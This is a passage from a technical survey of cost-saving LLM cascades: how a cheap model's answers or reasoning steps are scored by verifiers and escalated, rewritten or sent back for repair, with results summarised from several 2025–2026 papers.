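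Random audits are more useful for measurement. A person who grades 200 randomly chosen accepted answers will find about 28 mistakes if the true error rate is 14%, and about six if it is 3%. This small sample is enough to reveal a gap as large as the one in the experiment.

### A probability instead of a verdict

A bare "Pass" doesn't distinguish a clear case from a close one. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, get a graded signal by asking a model whether an answer is correct and reading the probabilities it gives to YES and NO as its next word:

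score = P(YES) ÷ (P(YES) + P(NO))

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.60 and NO 0.15, the score is 0.80. The model only has to output one word, but the operator needs access to its word probabilities.

Raw scores are often overconfident, so the researchers used 100 answers already known to be right or wrong to fit a curve that converts a raw score into a realistic probability. When scores are calibrated, 80% of the answers that receive 0.80, for example, are right. A calibrated score can serve as p in the rule at the start of this section.

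The test used a one-billion-parameter Llama model as the solver and an eight-billion-parameter one as the stronger model, on school science questions (ARC) and medical exam questions. The table shows the accuracy gained per extra unit of cost, relative to sending randomly chosen questions to the larger model without any check. The standard errors are 9 to 17 percentage points.

| Checker and signal | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MedQA | MedMCQA |
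|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver checks itself, YES/NO probability | −4% | −5% | −14% | −5% |
| Larger model states a score | +39% | +3% | −4% | 0% |
| Larger model, YES/NO probability | +118% | +38% | +6% | −4% |
| Same, average of five readings | +98% | +15% | −7% | +3% |

Having the solver check itself was no better than escalating at random. Using the larger model's YES/NO probability worked clearly better on the science questions, but no method helped reliably on the medical ones. Averaging five readings usually didn't help enough to justify the extra computation. These models are small and old, and an eight-billion-parameter checker may lack the medical knowledge to judge the answers.

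### Two thresholds and a careful check in between

When a quick check gives each answer a graded score, a system can escalate the doubtful answers instead of accepting or rejecting every one. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) set two thresholds. The system accepts answers that score above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a slower, more reliable check. They prove that a rule of this form is optimal if the quick check's score is calibrated.

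The thresholds depend on how bad each kind of mistake is and how much effort a careful check takes. Suppose a careful check has a loss of 1, accepting a wrong answer has a loss of 10, and rejecting a right one has a loss of 4. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected loss is 10 × (1 − p) for accepting it and 4p for rejecting it. Accepting has the lowest expected loss when p is above 0.9, rejecting does when p is below 0.25, and a careful check does in between. If the loss from a careful check were more than about 2.9, checking would never be worthwhile, and it would be best to accept answers with p above 0.71 and reject the rest.

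A useful score has to be sharp as well as calibrated, meaning that it is often close to 0 or 1. If the solver is right 85% of the time, a checker that gives every answer 0.85 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish between answers.

In practice, questions change over time and scores are rarely well calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues adjust the thresholds as results come in. The operator sets a target for the share of wrong answers accepted, say 15%, and another for the share of right answers rejected. Whenever a careful check finds a wrong answer, the upper threshold moves up if the quick check's score was above it and down if the score was below. The upward move is nearly six times as large as the downward one (85/15), so the threshold settles where about 15% of wrong answers score above it.

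This method also needs careful checks on a random sample of the answers outside the middle band. Without them, the system would never detect the wrong answers it accepted, the same problem Rajput and colleagues found. If the system checks one accepted answer in ten, it gives each result ten times the weight.

The guarantee holds whatever the questions, the solver or the cheap checker. With high probability, each error rate is at most its target plus a margin that shrinks as evidence accumulates. This margin can be large. With one random check in ten, a step size of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives a margin of 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers, 10 after 10,000 and 3 after 100,000. In the experiments, the error rates were much closer to their targets. The guarantee also covers only the average over all questions, so the error rate on hard ones can be well above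 the target.

Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on both whole answers and steps. GPT-4o-mini was the solver, and a DeepSeek model gave the quick scores. When the system rejected an answer or step, the solver could try again. On the hardest level of a set of competition maths problems, the method solved 60% with two careful checks per problem, while carefully checking every answer solved 63.5% with 2.8. The method reduced the number of careful checks more on easier problems, where the scores were sharper.

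The step-level experiments used four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, in which each step fills one cell. The targets in the table apply to both kinds of mistake.

| Rule | Puzzles solved | Careful checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Careful check on every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Two thresholds, 1% target | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Two thresholds, 5% target | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Two thresholds, 10% target | 39.0% | 1.24 |
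| Two thresholds, 30% target | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| Cheap scores only | 33.6% | 0 |

With a 1% target, the method needed 46% fewer careful checks and solved almost as many puzzles. Even a small error rate matters because one wrong digit can make the rest of the puzzle unsolvable.

The careful check in these tests compared the model's answer with the known answer, using GPT-4o for maths and a program for Sudoku. In a cascade, a person or a strong model would have to judge the answer instead. The guarantee would then limit disagreement with that judge, but would not cover the judge's own mistakes.

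### Choosing among several checkers

The best cheap checker may change as the questions get harder or easier. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) describes a system that gives each checker in a pool its own pair of thresholds and learns which checker to use. The system chooses a checker at random for each answer, but is less likely to choose one that is expensive or whose scores have turned out to be far from the truth.

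The test used two small Qwen models as checkers, a 20% target for both kinds of mistake, and a key-based check in the middle band. On maths problems, the system used the cheaper checker 55% of the time when the problems were easy and 19% when they were hard. It solved 73.3% of the problems, compared with 67.8% and 69.8% for the two checkers alone, at a slightly lower cost. It missed 16% of errors, while the single checkers missed 77% and 58% despite having the same target.

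The improvement may not have come from choosing between checkers, because the new system also took into account how many of the solver's five attempts agreed with the answer, which the single checkers didn't know. This information probably mattered a lot, since both Qwen models gave even wrong maths answers an average score of about 0.83. The single checkers' high missed-error rates also show that the guarantee by Kiyani and colleagues is weak over a few hundred problems.

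### Spending more effort on doubtful steps

A checker can also vary how much analysis it gives each step. In *Dyve*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to check solutions one step at a time. For a step that looks clearly correct, the model writes a single plus sign. For any other step, it writes an analysis of up to 8,192 tokens before giving its verdict. It stops at the first error. The model learned from examples which steps to analyze, rather than following a fixed rule.

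The table compares Dyve with versions of the same model trained to give only short replies or only long ones. The scores are F1 on the four parts of ProcessBench.

| Version | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short replies only | 66.3 | 56.0 | 36.1 | 37.7 |
| Dyve | 68.5 | 58.3 | 49.0 | 47.2 |
| Long analyses only | 70.0 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 49.6 |
| Share of Dyve's replies that were short | 27.5% | 30.7% | 41.0% | 32.6% |

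Dyve scored one to two and a half points lower than analysing every step did. Short replies were nearly as good on the easier problems but much worse on the olympiad problems, so the long analyses matter most for those. The saving is limited because Dyve still wrote an analysis for more than half the steps in every set.

*Solve-Detect-Verify* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes FlexiVe, a verifier from the same group that reads the whole solution each time. It first checks the solution quickly a number of times, each time identifying the first wrong step or finding none. If enough of these checks agree, it returns their answer. Otherwise it makes one slow check for every eight quick ones and uses the slow checks' results instead.

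With 32 quick checks, FlexiVe averaged an F1 of 79.7 on ProcessBench, compared with 86.3 for a vote among 64 slow checks. A quick check produces roughly 27 to 40 times fewer tokens than a slow one, so 32 quick checks produce about as many tokens as one slow check. The total is therefore equivalent to one to five slow checks instead of 64. These figures exclude the compute used to reread the solution for every check.

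If all the quick checks miss an error, FlexiVe accepts the solution without a slow check. Similarly, Dyve marks a false step as correct with a plus sign if the step looks right. Running slow checks on a small random sample of the cases accepted after only quick checks would show how often this happens.

### Does a third model help?

If one escalation saves money, a chain of increasingly expensive models might save more. Bouchard (2026) tested this in *Is Escalation Worth It?* with eight models and five sets of questions on maths, code and general knowledge. For each budget, he chose the best combination of models and thresholds on half of the questions and measured its accuracy on the other half. He based the decision to escalate on nine scores derived from the solver's own output, such as the probabilities of the words it wrote, rather than on a separate checker.

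Cascades of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model for the same money. Allowing more models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and at most 0.43 points in the other 17. This is partly because longer cascades have more settings to tune, so they are more likely to fit quirks of the first half of the questions, which was used for tuning.

The main reason Bouchard gives also matters for cascades of two models. A score can predict well whether the solver is wrong and still be a poor guide to escalation. Suppose a solver gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, the stronger model would get 25 of those right, and the budget covers 15 escalations. If one score picks the 15 questions that are too hard for both models, escalation gains nothing. If another picks 15 that the stronger model can solve, escalation gains 15 right answers. The two scores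 look equally accurate at predicting the solver's errors, because every answer they escalated was wrong.

Bouchard confirmed this with artificial scores that ranked a right answer above a wrong one 90% of the time. When the scores depended only on whether the current model was right, a third model added 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the five sets. The gain disappeared when the scores also reflected how hard the question was for all models, even though they were just as accurate about the current model. On the maths questions, the score that depended most on difficulty did slightly worse than escalating at random.

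He left out separate checkers because of their cost, but the same reasoning applies to them. If a checker finds a definite mistake, such as 60 − 24 = 34, the stronger model will probably avoid it, so escalation is likely to help. If the checker is the stronger model itself and gives a low score only because it can't tell whether a hard argument works, it may well fail to solve the problem too. For such cases, Fanconi and van der Schaar's system has a third option of passing the question to a human expert when the models' estimates are too uncertain.

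## After a step is flagged, should the stronger model redo everything or only that step?

If the checker returns only "Fail", a cascade can have the stronger model answer from scratch or ask the solver to try again without identifying the error. If the checker also identifies the first wrong step, the cascade has more options. On the pens problem, the stronger model could keep "4 × 15 = 60" and finish the solution from there. It could also write only "60 − 24 = 36" and leave the division to the solver. Or the solver could fix the step itself, after a note that 60 − 24 is not 34.

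The table compares these responses for a ten-step solution with its first error at step 4, assuming 100 tokens per step.

| Response | Tokens the stronger model writes | Effect of a flag that comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from scratch | 1,000 | None |
| Continue from the last good step | 700 | The error stays in the part it builds on |
| Rewrite the flagged step only | 100 | The error stays in the part it builds on |
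| Return the step to the solver | A short note, or nothing | The solver may work on a step that only inherited the error |

Redoing only part of the answer depends on the flag being on the right step. Even GPT-5 put its first flag on the wrong step in more than a quarter of the flawed olympiad proofs it caught.

### Rewriting one step

Kapoor, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *TRIM*, built a system that rewrites only the flagged step. The solver was Qwen2.5-3B and the stronger model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The checker was neither of these but a process reward model for maths with seven billion parameters. The system works while the solver is writing:

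1. Qwen writes one step, ending at a blank line.
2. The process reward model reads the question and the steps so far, and scores the new step.
3. If the score is below a threshold k, Claude writes a replacement. It sees the accepted steps but not the rejected one.
4. Qwen carries on from the accepted or rewritten step, until it reaches an answer or 30 steps.

Raising k leads to more rewrites and usually more accuracy. But the rule uses only the latest score, so it can waste money. If the checker missed an error in step 2, rewriting step 6 probably won't save the solution. Kapoor and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to decide when to rewrite a step, using the latest score, the lowest earlier score, and the step's length and position. In training, the network received a reward of 1 for a right final answer, with λ subtracted for each token Claude wrote. At λ = 0.0005, a 100-token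 rewrite lowers the reward by 0.05, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points.

A third version treats the scores as uncertain evidence. It assumes that a solution is in one of three states: everything is correct so far, only the latest step is wrong, or an earlier step is wrong and the solution is beyond repair. It uses human step labels from ProcessBench to estimate how often the process reward model gives each score in each state. Suppose one step in ten is wrong, and the model gives a score near 0.4 to 20% of wrong steps and 5% of correct ones. Out of 1,000 steps, 20 wrong ones and 45 correct ones get that score, so a step that gets it is still more likely to be right than wrong. The system weighs these probabilities against the resources a rewrite would use and plans several steps ahead.

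The published figures imply that Qwen alone solved about 65% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and Claude alone about 82%. On the harder AIME problems, Qwen solved about 11% and Claude about 28%. The table shows how well each rule did when Claude wrote 20% as many tokens as it would working alone, and how much Claude had to write to close 95% of the gap between the two models' scores.

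| Rule | MATH-500 accuracy at 20% | AIME accuracy at 20% | Claude tokens to close 95% of gap, MATH-500 | Same, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 80.4% | 19.0% | 25% | 43% |
| Trained network | 82.2% | 22.9% | 17% | 38% |
| Uncertain scores | 81.2% | 22.5% | 18% | 28% |

On MATH-500, the two more elaborate rules roughly matched Claude while using 80% fewer Claude tokens. On AIME, they closed only about two-thirds of the gap with Claude on the same token budget.

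With 30% of the tokens, the trained network reached 87.0% on MATH-500, well above Claude alone, probably because only the combined system had a checker. Checking Claude's own steps in the same way would have made the comparison fairer.

### What the 80% leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues count only the tokens that Claude generates. They leave out Claude's input tokens, the tokens Qwen generates, and the tokens the process reward model processes, although that model scores every step and has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen.

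Claude wrote about 80 tokens per question to close 95% of the gap on MATH-500, compared with about 460 when it worked alone. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of reading a token at 10–15% of the cost of writing one. If those 80 tokens came from two calls, and Claude read 300 tokens of question and earlier steps each time, the reading would cost as much as writing about 75 more tokens. That would nearly double the cost of Claude's contribution, to about a third of the cost of using Claude alone. Kapoor and colleagues suggest a 20% surcharge as a cautious allowance, which looks too low for short rewrites of long solutions.

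An operator who runs both models can have the large model process the solver's text as it appears, which avoids most of the delay from rereading. In a test with open models, the threshold rule was 1.4 to 2.75 times as fast as the 32-billion-parameter model working alone. The Claude experiments could not use this technique because the public interface doesn't allow it.

The savings also depend on the checker. When Kapoor and colleagues degraded the scores, the threshold rule needed 83% of Claude's usual tokens, up from 47%, to close 95% of the gap on OlympiadBench. A network trained on the degraded scores needed 45% for the same result.

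In another test, the stronger model was also the checker, as in most cascades in this report. Qwen3-32B scored each step of a 1.7-billion-parameter solver from 0 to 9 on GPQA-Diamond and rewrote the low-scoring steps. This closed 95% of the gap between the two models using 62% of the tokens Qwen3-32B usually needs, a much smaller reduction than in maths with a dedicated scorer.

### One step, the rest, or everything?

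Kapoor and colleagues also tried letting Claude finish the solution after the first flag. The closest comparison for a restart is their version of AutoMix, an earlier cascade in which the solver finishes first and Claude then answers the whole question if the scores look bad. All three methods used the same process reward model. The table shows how much of its usual output Claude had to write to close 95% of the gap.

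| What Claude does after a flag | MATH-500 | AIME | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from scratch (AutoMix) | 54% | 81% | 72% | 46% |
| Writes all remaining steps | 39% | 68% | 66% | 60% |
| Rewrites the flagged step | 25% | 43% | 47% | 35% |

Rewriting one step was the cheapest on all four sets. AutoMix differs from the other two methods in how it decides to escalate, so the last two rows give a cleaner comparison. False alarms must explain part of the difference. If the checker wrongly flags step 2, Claude writes nearly the whole solution in a takeover but only one step in a rewrite.

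Kapoor and colleagues' explanation is that a solution usually goes wrong at a few decisive points, and the solver can handle the rest. At a middling threshold on AIME, 49 problems became solvable only because of Claude's rewrites, and 37 of them needed three or fewer. However, these solutions were short. Claude averaged about 870 tokens on AIME when it worked alone, far fewer than a model that reasons at length would use.

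### When the large model judges every draft

Two related systems have the large model check the drafts itself. One is *SpecReason* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which was designed to make a slow reasoning model faster. A model with 1.5 billion parameters drafts each step, and a 32-billion-parameter model rates the step's usefulness with a digit from 0 to 9. If the rating is below a threshold such as 7, the large model writes the step instead.

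Each check is fast because the large model keeps its processing of the earlier text in memory. It reads only about 70 new tokens, which takes about as long as writing one or two. A customer who pays for each call through a public API would not get the same benefit.

SpecReason was 1.4 to 3.0 times as fast as the large model alone, and 0.4 to 9.0 points more accurate. The accuracy gain was measured with answers limited to 8,192 tokens, and more solutions finished within that limit because the small model's steps are shorter. The rating measures whether a step is useful, not whether it is true. Pan and colleagues accept some false steps on the grounds that reasoning models often correct themselves later.

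*Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025), or RSD, came slightly earlier and, like TRIM, uses a process reward model as the checker. In standard speculative decoding, a small model drafts a few words and a large one keeps those consistent with its own predictions. RSD instead keeps any draft step with a high score, even if the large model would have written something different. It needed up to 4.4 times less computation than the large model alone, and its average accuracy was up to 3.5 points higher than that of speculative decoding.

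The paper proves that, for a fixed budget of rewrites, a simple cutoff gives the next step the highest expected score from the process reward model. This doesn't guarantee that the cutoff will catch errors the reward model rates highly. The proof also considers only one step at a time, so TRIM's more elaborate rules could still improve on a cutoff.

In *SpecCoT* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the large model writes the opening words of the solution, then the small model drafts several versions of each following step. The large model picks one by generating a single token, or rejects them all and writes the step itself. Shi and colleagues report that this ran 1.7 to 4.1 times as fast with "comparable accuracy", but the individual results are less favourable.

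| Large model and test | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with SpecCoT | Speed-up | Steps where it rejected every draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, GSM8K | 91.6% | 83.5% | 3.2 | 8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, MATH-500 | 93.6% | 86.4% | 4.1 | 15% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AMC23 | 84.2% | 72.0% | 1.7 | 30% |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.4% | 3.3 | 19% |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 97.4% | 93.4% | 3.1 | 29% |
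| QwQ-32B, AMC23 | 69.2% | 78.0% | 2.0 | 47% |

The largest speed-up came with more than twice as many wrong answers, 13.6% instead of 6.4%. QwQ more often rejected all the drafts, and it lost less accuracy. It gained on AMC23, a set of competition problems, for the same reason SpecReason did. QwQ alone often needed more tokens than the limit allowed.

### Routing without a checker

A system can also choose which model writes each step without judging whether the steps are right. *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called STEER, which uses the writing model's own confidence. STEER averages the raw scores the model gave to the words it chose, counting only mathematical expressions on maths problems. The scores from many questions form two overlapping groups, one confident and one not. If the latest step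 probably belongs to the confident group, the small model writes the next one. Otherwise, the large model does.

STEER never rewrites a step other than the first. It leaves a doubtful step in the solution and brings in the large model after it. It also can't detect a mistake the small model is confident about. If the small model had no doubts about "60 − 24 = 34" in the pens problem, it would continue from there.

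With two Gemma models, STEER matched the larger model's average accuracy on three maths sets (44.9%) using 18% less computation. SpecReason saved about as much computation but scored 41.4%, so this test did not reproduce its earlier accuracy gain. With two Qwen maths models, RSD scored 40.5% and STEER 39.3%, though RSD used more computation. RSD's process reward model had been trained on Qwen's maths models, which suggests that an outside checker is most useful when its training matches the solver's style. STEER's headline result is 20% higher accuracy on AIME than the large Qwen model, with 48% less computation. That 20% is a relative gain, from 8.3% to 10.0%, or two more correct answers out of 120 questions.

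Ye, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a router called RoRo to decide when to call the large model, in *Rubric-Guided Process Reward for Stepwise Model Routing*. TRIM's network learns only from final answers and costs, so it gets full credit for a wasteful sequence of decisions that happens to work. RoRo's training adds a reward for the decisions themselves. For each question, one model writes criteria for judging the decisions, and another scores each attempt against them. Neither model runs after training. The finished router relies on the solver's uncertainty about its words, so it has no checker either.

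Ye and colleagues compared all these methods using a small Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and a large one with 14 billion. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of questions when total computation was at most 20%, 40% or 60% of what the large model uses alone. Alone, the small model averaged 54.5% and the large one 73.1%.

| Method | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice at each step | 56.0% | 59.8% | 63.4% |
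| SpecCoT | 57.4% | 61.7% | 66.5% |
| RSD | 57.9% | 62.9% | 66.8% |
| STEER | 58.4% | 62.9% | 67.3% |
| SpecReason | 58.7% | 62.4% | 66.6% |
| TRIM | 59.3% | 63.8% | 68.6% |
| RoRo | 61.0% | 65.5% | 70.0% |

RoRo did best, but even with 60% of the computation it scored three points below the large model. TRIM did much worse than in its own paper. On MATH-500, it closed only 37% of the gap between the two models with a 20% budget, whereas Kapoor and colleagues' rules closed 93% or more.

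Most of the difference probably comes from what each paper counts. Ye and colleagues include the small model's work, counting each of its tokens as 12% of a large-model token. If the small model drafts as much text as the large one would write, the drafts alone use more than half of the 20% budget. Small models can also write more than large ones. In a test by Shi and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 2,736 tokens per GSM8K question and a 32-billion-parameter one wrote 634, so the small model was slightly slower. Ye and colleagues also used models that reason at length, and they chose the best threshold for each budget after seeing the test results, which inflates the results of every method in the table.

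### Sending the error back to the solver

The weaker model can sometimes repair a flagged step without help from a stronger one. Tyen and colleagues found in 2023 that models struggled to find mistakes but could correct them when told where they were.

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) applies step-by-step checking to questions that require combining facts from several documents. The solver states one fact at a time, such as who directed a film, and a checker with eight billion parameters compares it with ten supplied passages. If the passages don't support the fact, the checker returns a diagnosis and guidance on how to fix the problem, and the solver has up to three more tries. The checker was trained on 11,500 examples, most of them containing errors that a larger model had inserted into sound reasoning.

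Average accuracy across five solvers and three question sets was 76.7% with no check, 75.2% when the solvers checked their own work, and 85.6% with SAFE. Kwon and colleagues also tested each kind of feedback separately for three of the solvers.

| Solver | No check | Self-check | Diagnosis only | Guidance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6% | 74.3% | 77.9% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
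| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 74.9% | 81.9% | 85.5% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.6% | 77.5% | 84.3% | 85.9% | 86.3% |

A diagnosis helped every solver, and guidance helped more. But guidance can include what the next step should be, so the checker may be doing part of the solving. With guidance, all three solvers finished within a point of each other after starting 14 points apart, as you would expect if the checker's ability set the limit. SAFE also helped two stronger solvers, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, by about three points each, although 300 test questions are too few to measure such gains precisely.

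In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) replaced the checking model with an ordinary program. As the solver writes, the program picks out equations and calculates both sides, trying sample values for any variables. If the sides differ, it deletes everything after that line and adds a short note worded as if the solver had written it. On the pens problem, it would write that the left side is 36 and the right side is 34, and that the step needs redoing. The solver then continues, and the program interrupts at most three times per question.

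| Solver | Accuracy, unchecked | Accuracy, checked | Answers interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 22% |

The test used 2,700 problems in symbolic maths. Each check took about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the solvers wrote only 6–7% more tokens. Depending on the solver, the program found a violation in 22–72% of the wrong answers, and 21–51% of those became correct after the interruption. The program can't detect a misread question or a bad strategy, because it checks each equation without context.

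The program interrupted 53% of Qwen3-30B's answers, although only 38% of the unchecked answers were wrong. Many of the interrupted solutions must therefore have been on course for a correct answer, either because the solver would have corrected the slip itself or because the equation was valid under the conditions of the problem. Sending every flagged question to a stronger model would have spent a lot of compute on these unnecessary interruptions. Here each interruption added a few hundred tokens at most, and accuracy still rose. A checker that raises many false alarms can be used if the response to each flag takes little compute.

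Self-repair works best for mistakes the solver usually avoids. For Qwen3-30B, 82% of the improvement came from problems it had solved one to three times in four other attempts. It improved much less on problems it had never solved. So it would make sense to let the solver try to repair a flagged step first, and call the stronger model only if that fails. Elimelech and colleagues did not test this combination.

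### When a borrowed beginning misleads

Continuing another model's reasoning can be harder than starting over. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) tested how well 15 open models recover from a bad start. They took questions that a model could already solve, cut off its reasoning partway, and inserted some of its reasoning about a different question. The model then had to finish answering the original question.

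On maths questions that all 15 models could solve, the models recovered 74.9% of the time on average, and on coding questions 59.1%. Skill at solving problems was a poor predictor of recovery. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the models at maths, recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time. A model that is good enough to take over a question may still be bad at ignoring the reasoning it receives.

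The inserted text looked like the model's own thinking but was off topic. A solver's false step is on topic, so it is harder to spot but less disruptive. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better.

The same study suggests that handing the work back to the solver can fail when the questions are too hard for it. Li and Goyal gave ten weaker models the start of a stronger model's reasoning on maths questions they could almost never solve. On the questions common to all ten, no model then succeeded more than 9.2% of the time. TRIM does better partly because many of its questions are within the solver's ability, and partly because Claude can step in again later.

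*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) reports that a model that scored 50.3% on its own scored 70.3% when it continued from a correct beginning and 38.3% from a wrong one, each about 30% of a full solution. Since a correct beginning adds 20 points and a wrong one subtracts 12, keeping the beginning raises accuracy on average if it is correct more than 37.5% of the time. The correct steps of a failed solution may help less than this suggests, because they can be true without leading toward the answer. After training on wrong beginnings, the model lost only 6.5 points from a wrong beginning, but it also gained only 12.1 from a correct one.

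In examples from *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), a model that had to rewrite the last quarter of its own flawed solution usually continued the same mistaken reasoning. This is a reason to give the stronger model only the steps before the first wrong one, and perhaps to remove another step or two when the checker may have flagged the error late.

The prompt to the stronger model should also leave out the solver's final answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 grade-school problems with a wrong answer added to the prompt. The model gave that answer 59% of the time when it appeared as the last step of the reasoning, but only 2% of the time when it was in a header above the question. A stronger model might be less affected, but removing the answer has no downside.

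The model that takes over also needs to reason before it answers. In *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), models that had to answer immediately gained little from a partial solution to an AIME problem unless the solution was nearly complete. They often did better when they could continue the reasoning.

Keeping the correct steps before an error isn't always worthwhile. When Ling and colleagues passed verified steps to Gemini, doing so saved money on AIME but cost more on GSM8K. If the first error is at step 2 of 10, keeping step 1 saves at most about a tenth of the stronger model's writing, so restarting loses little and avoids the risk that step 1 contains an error the checker missed.
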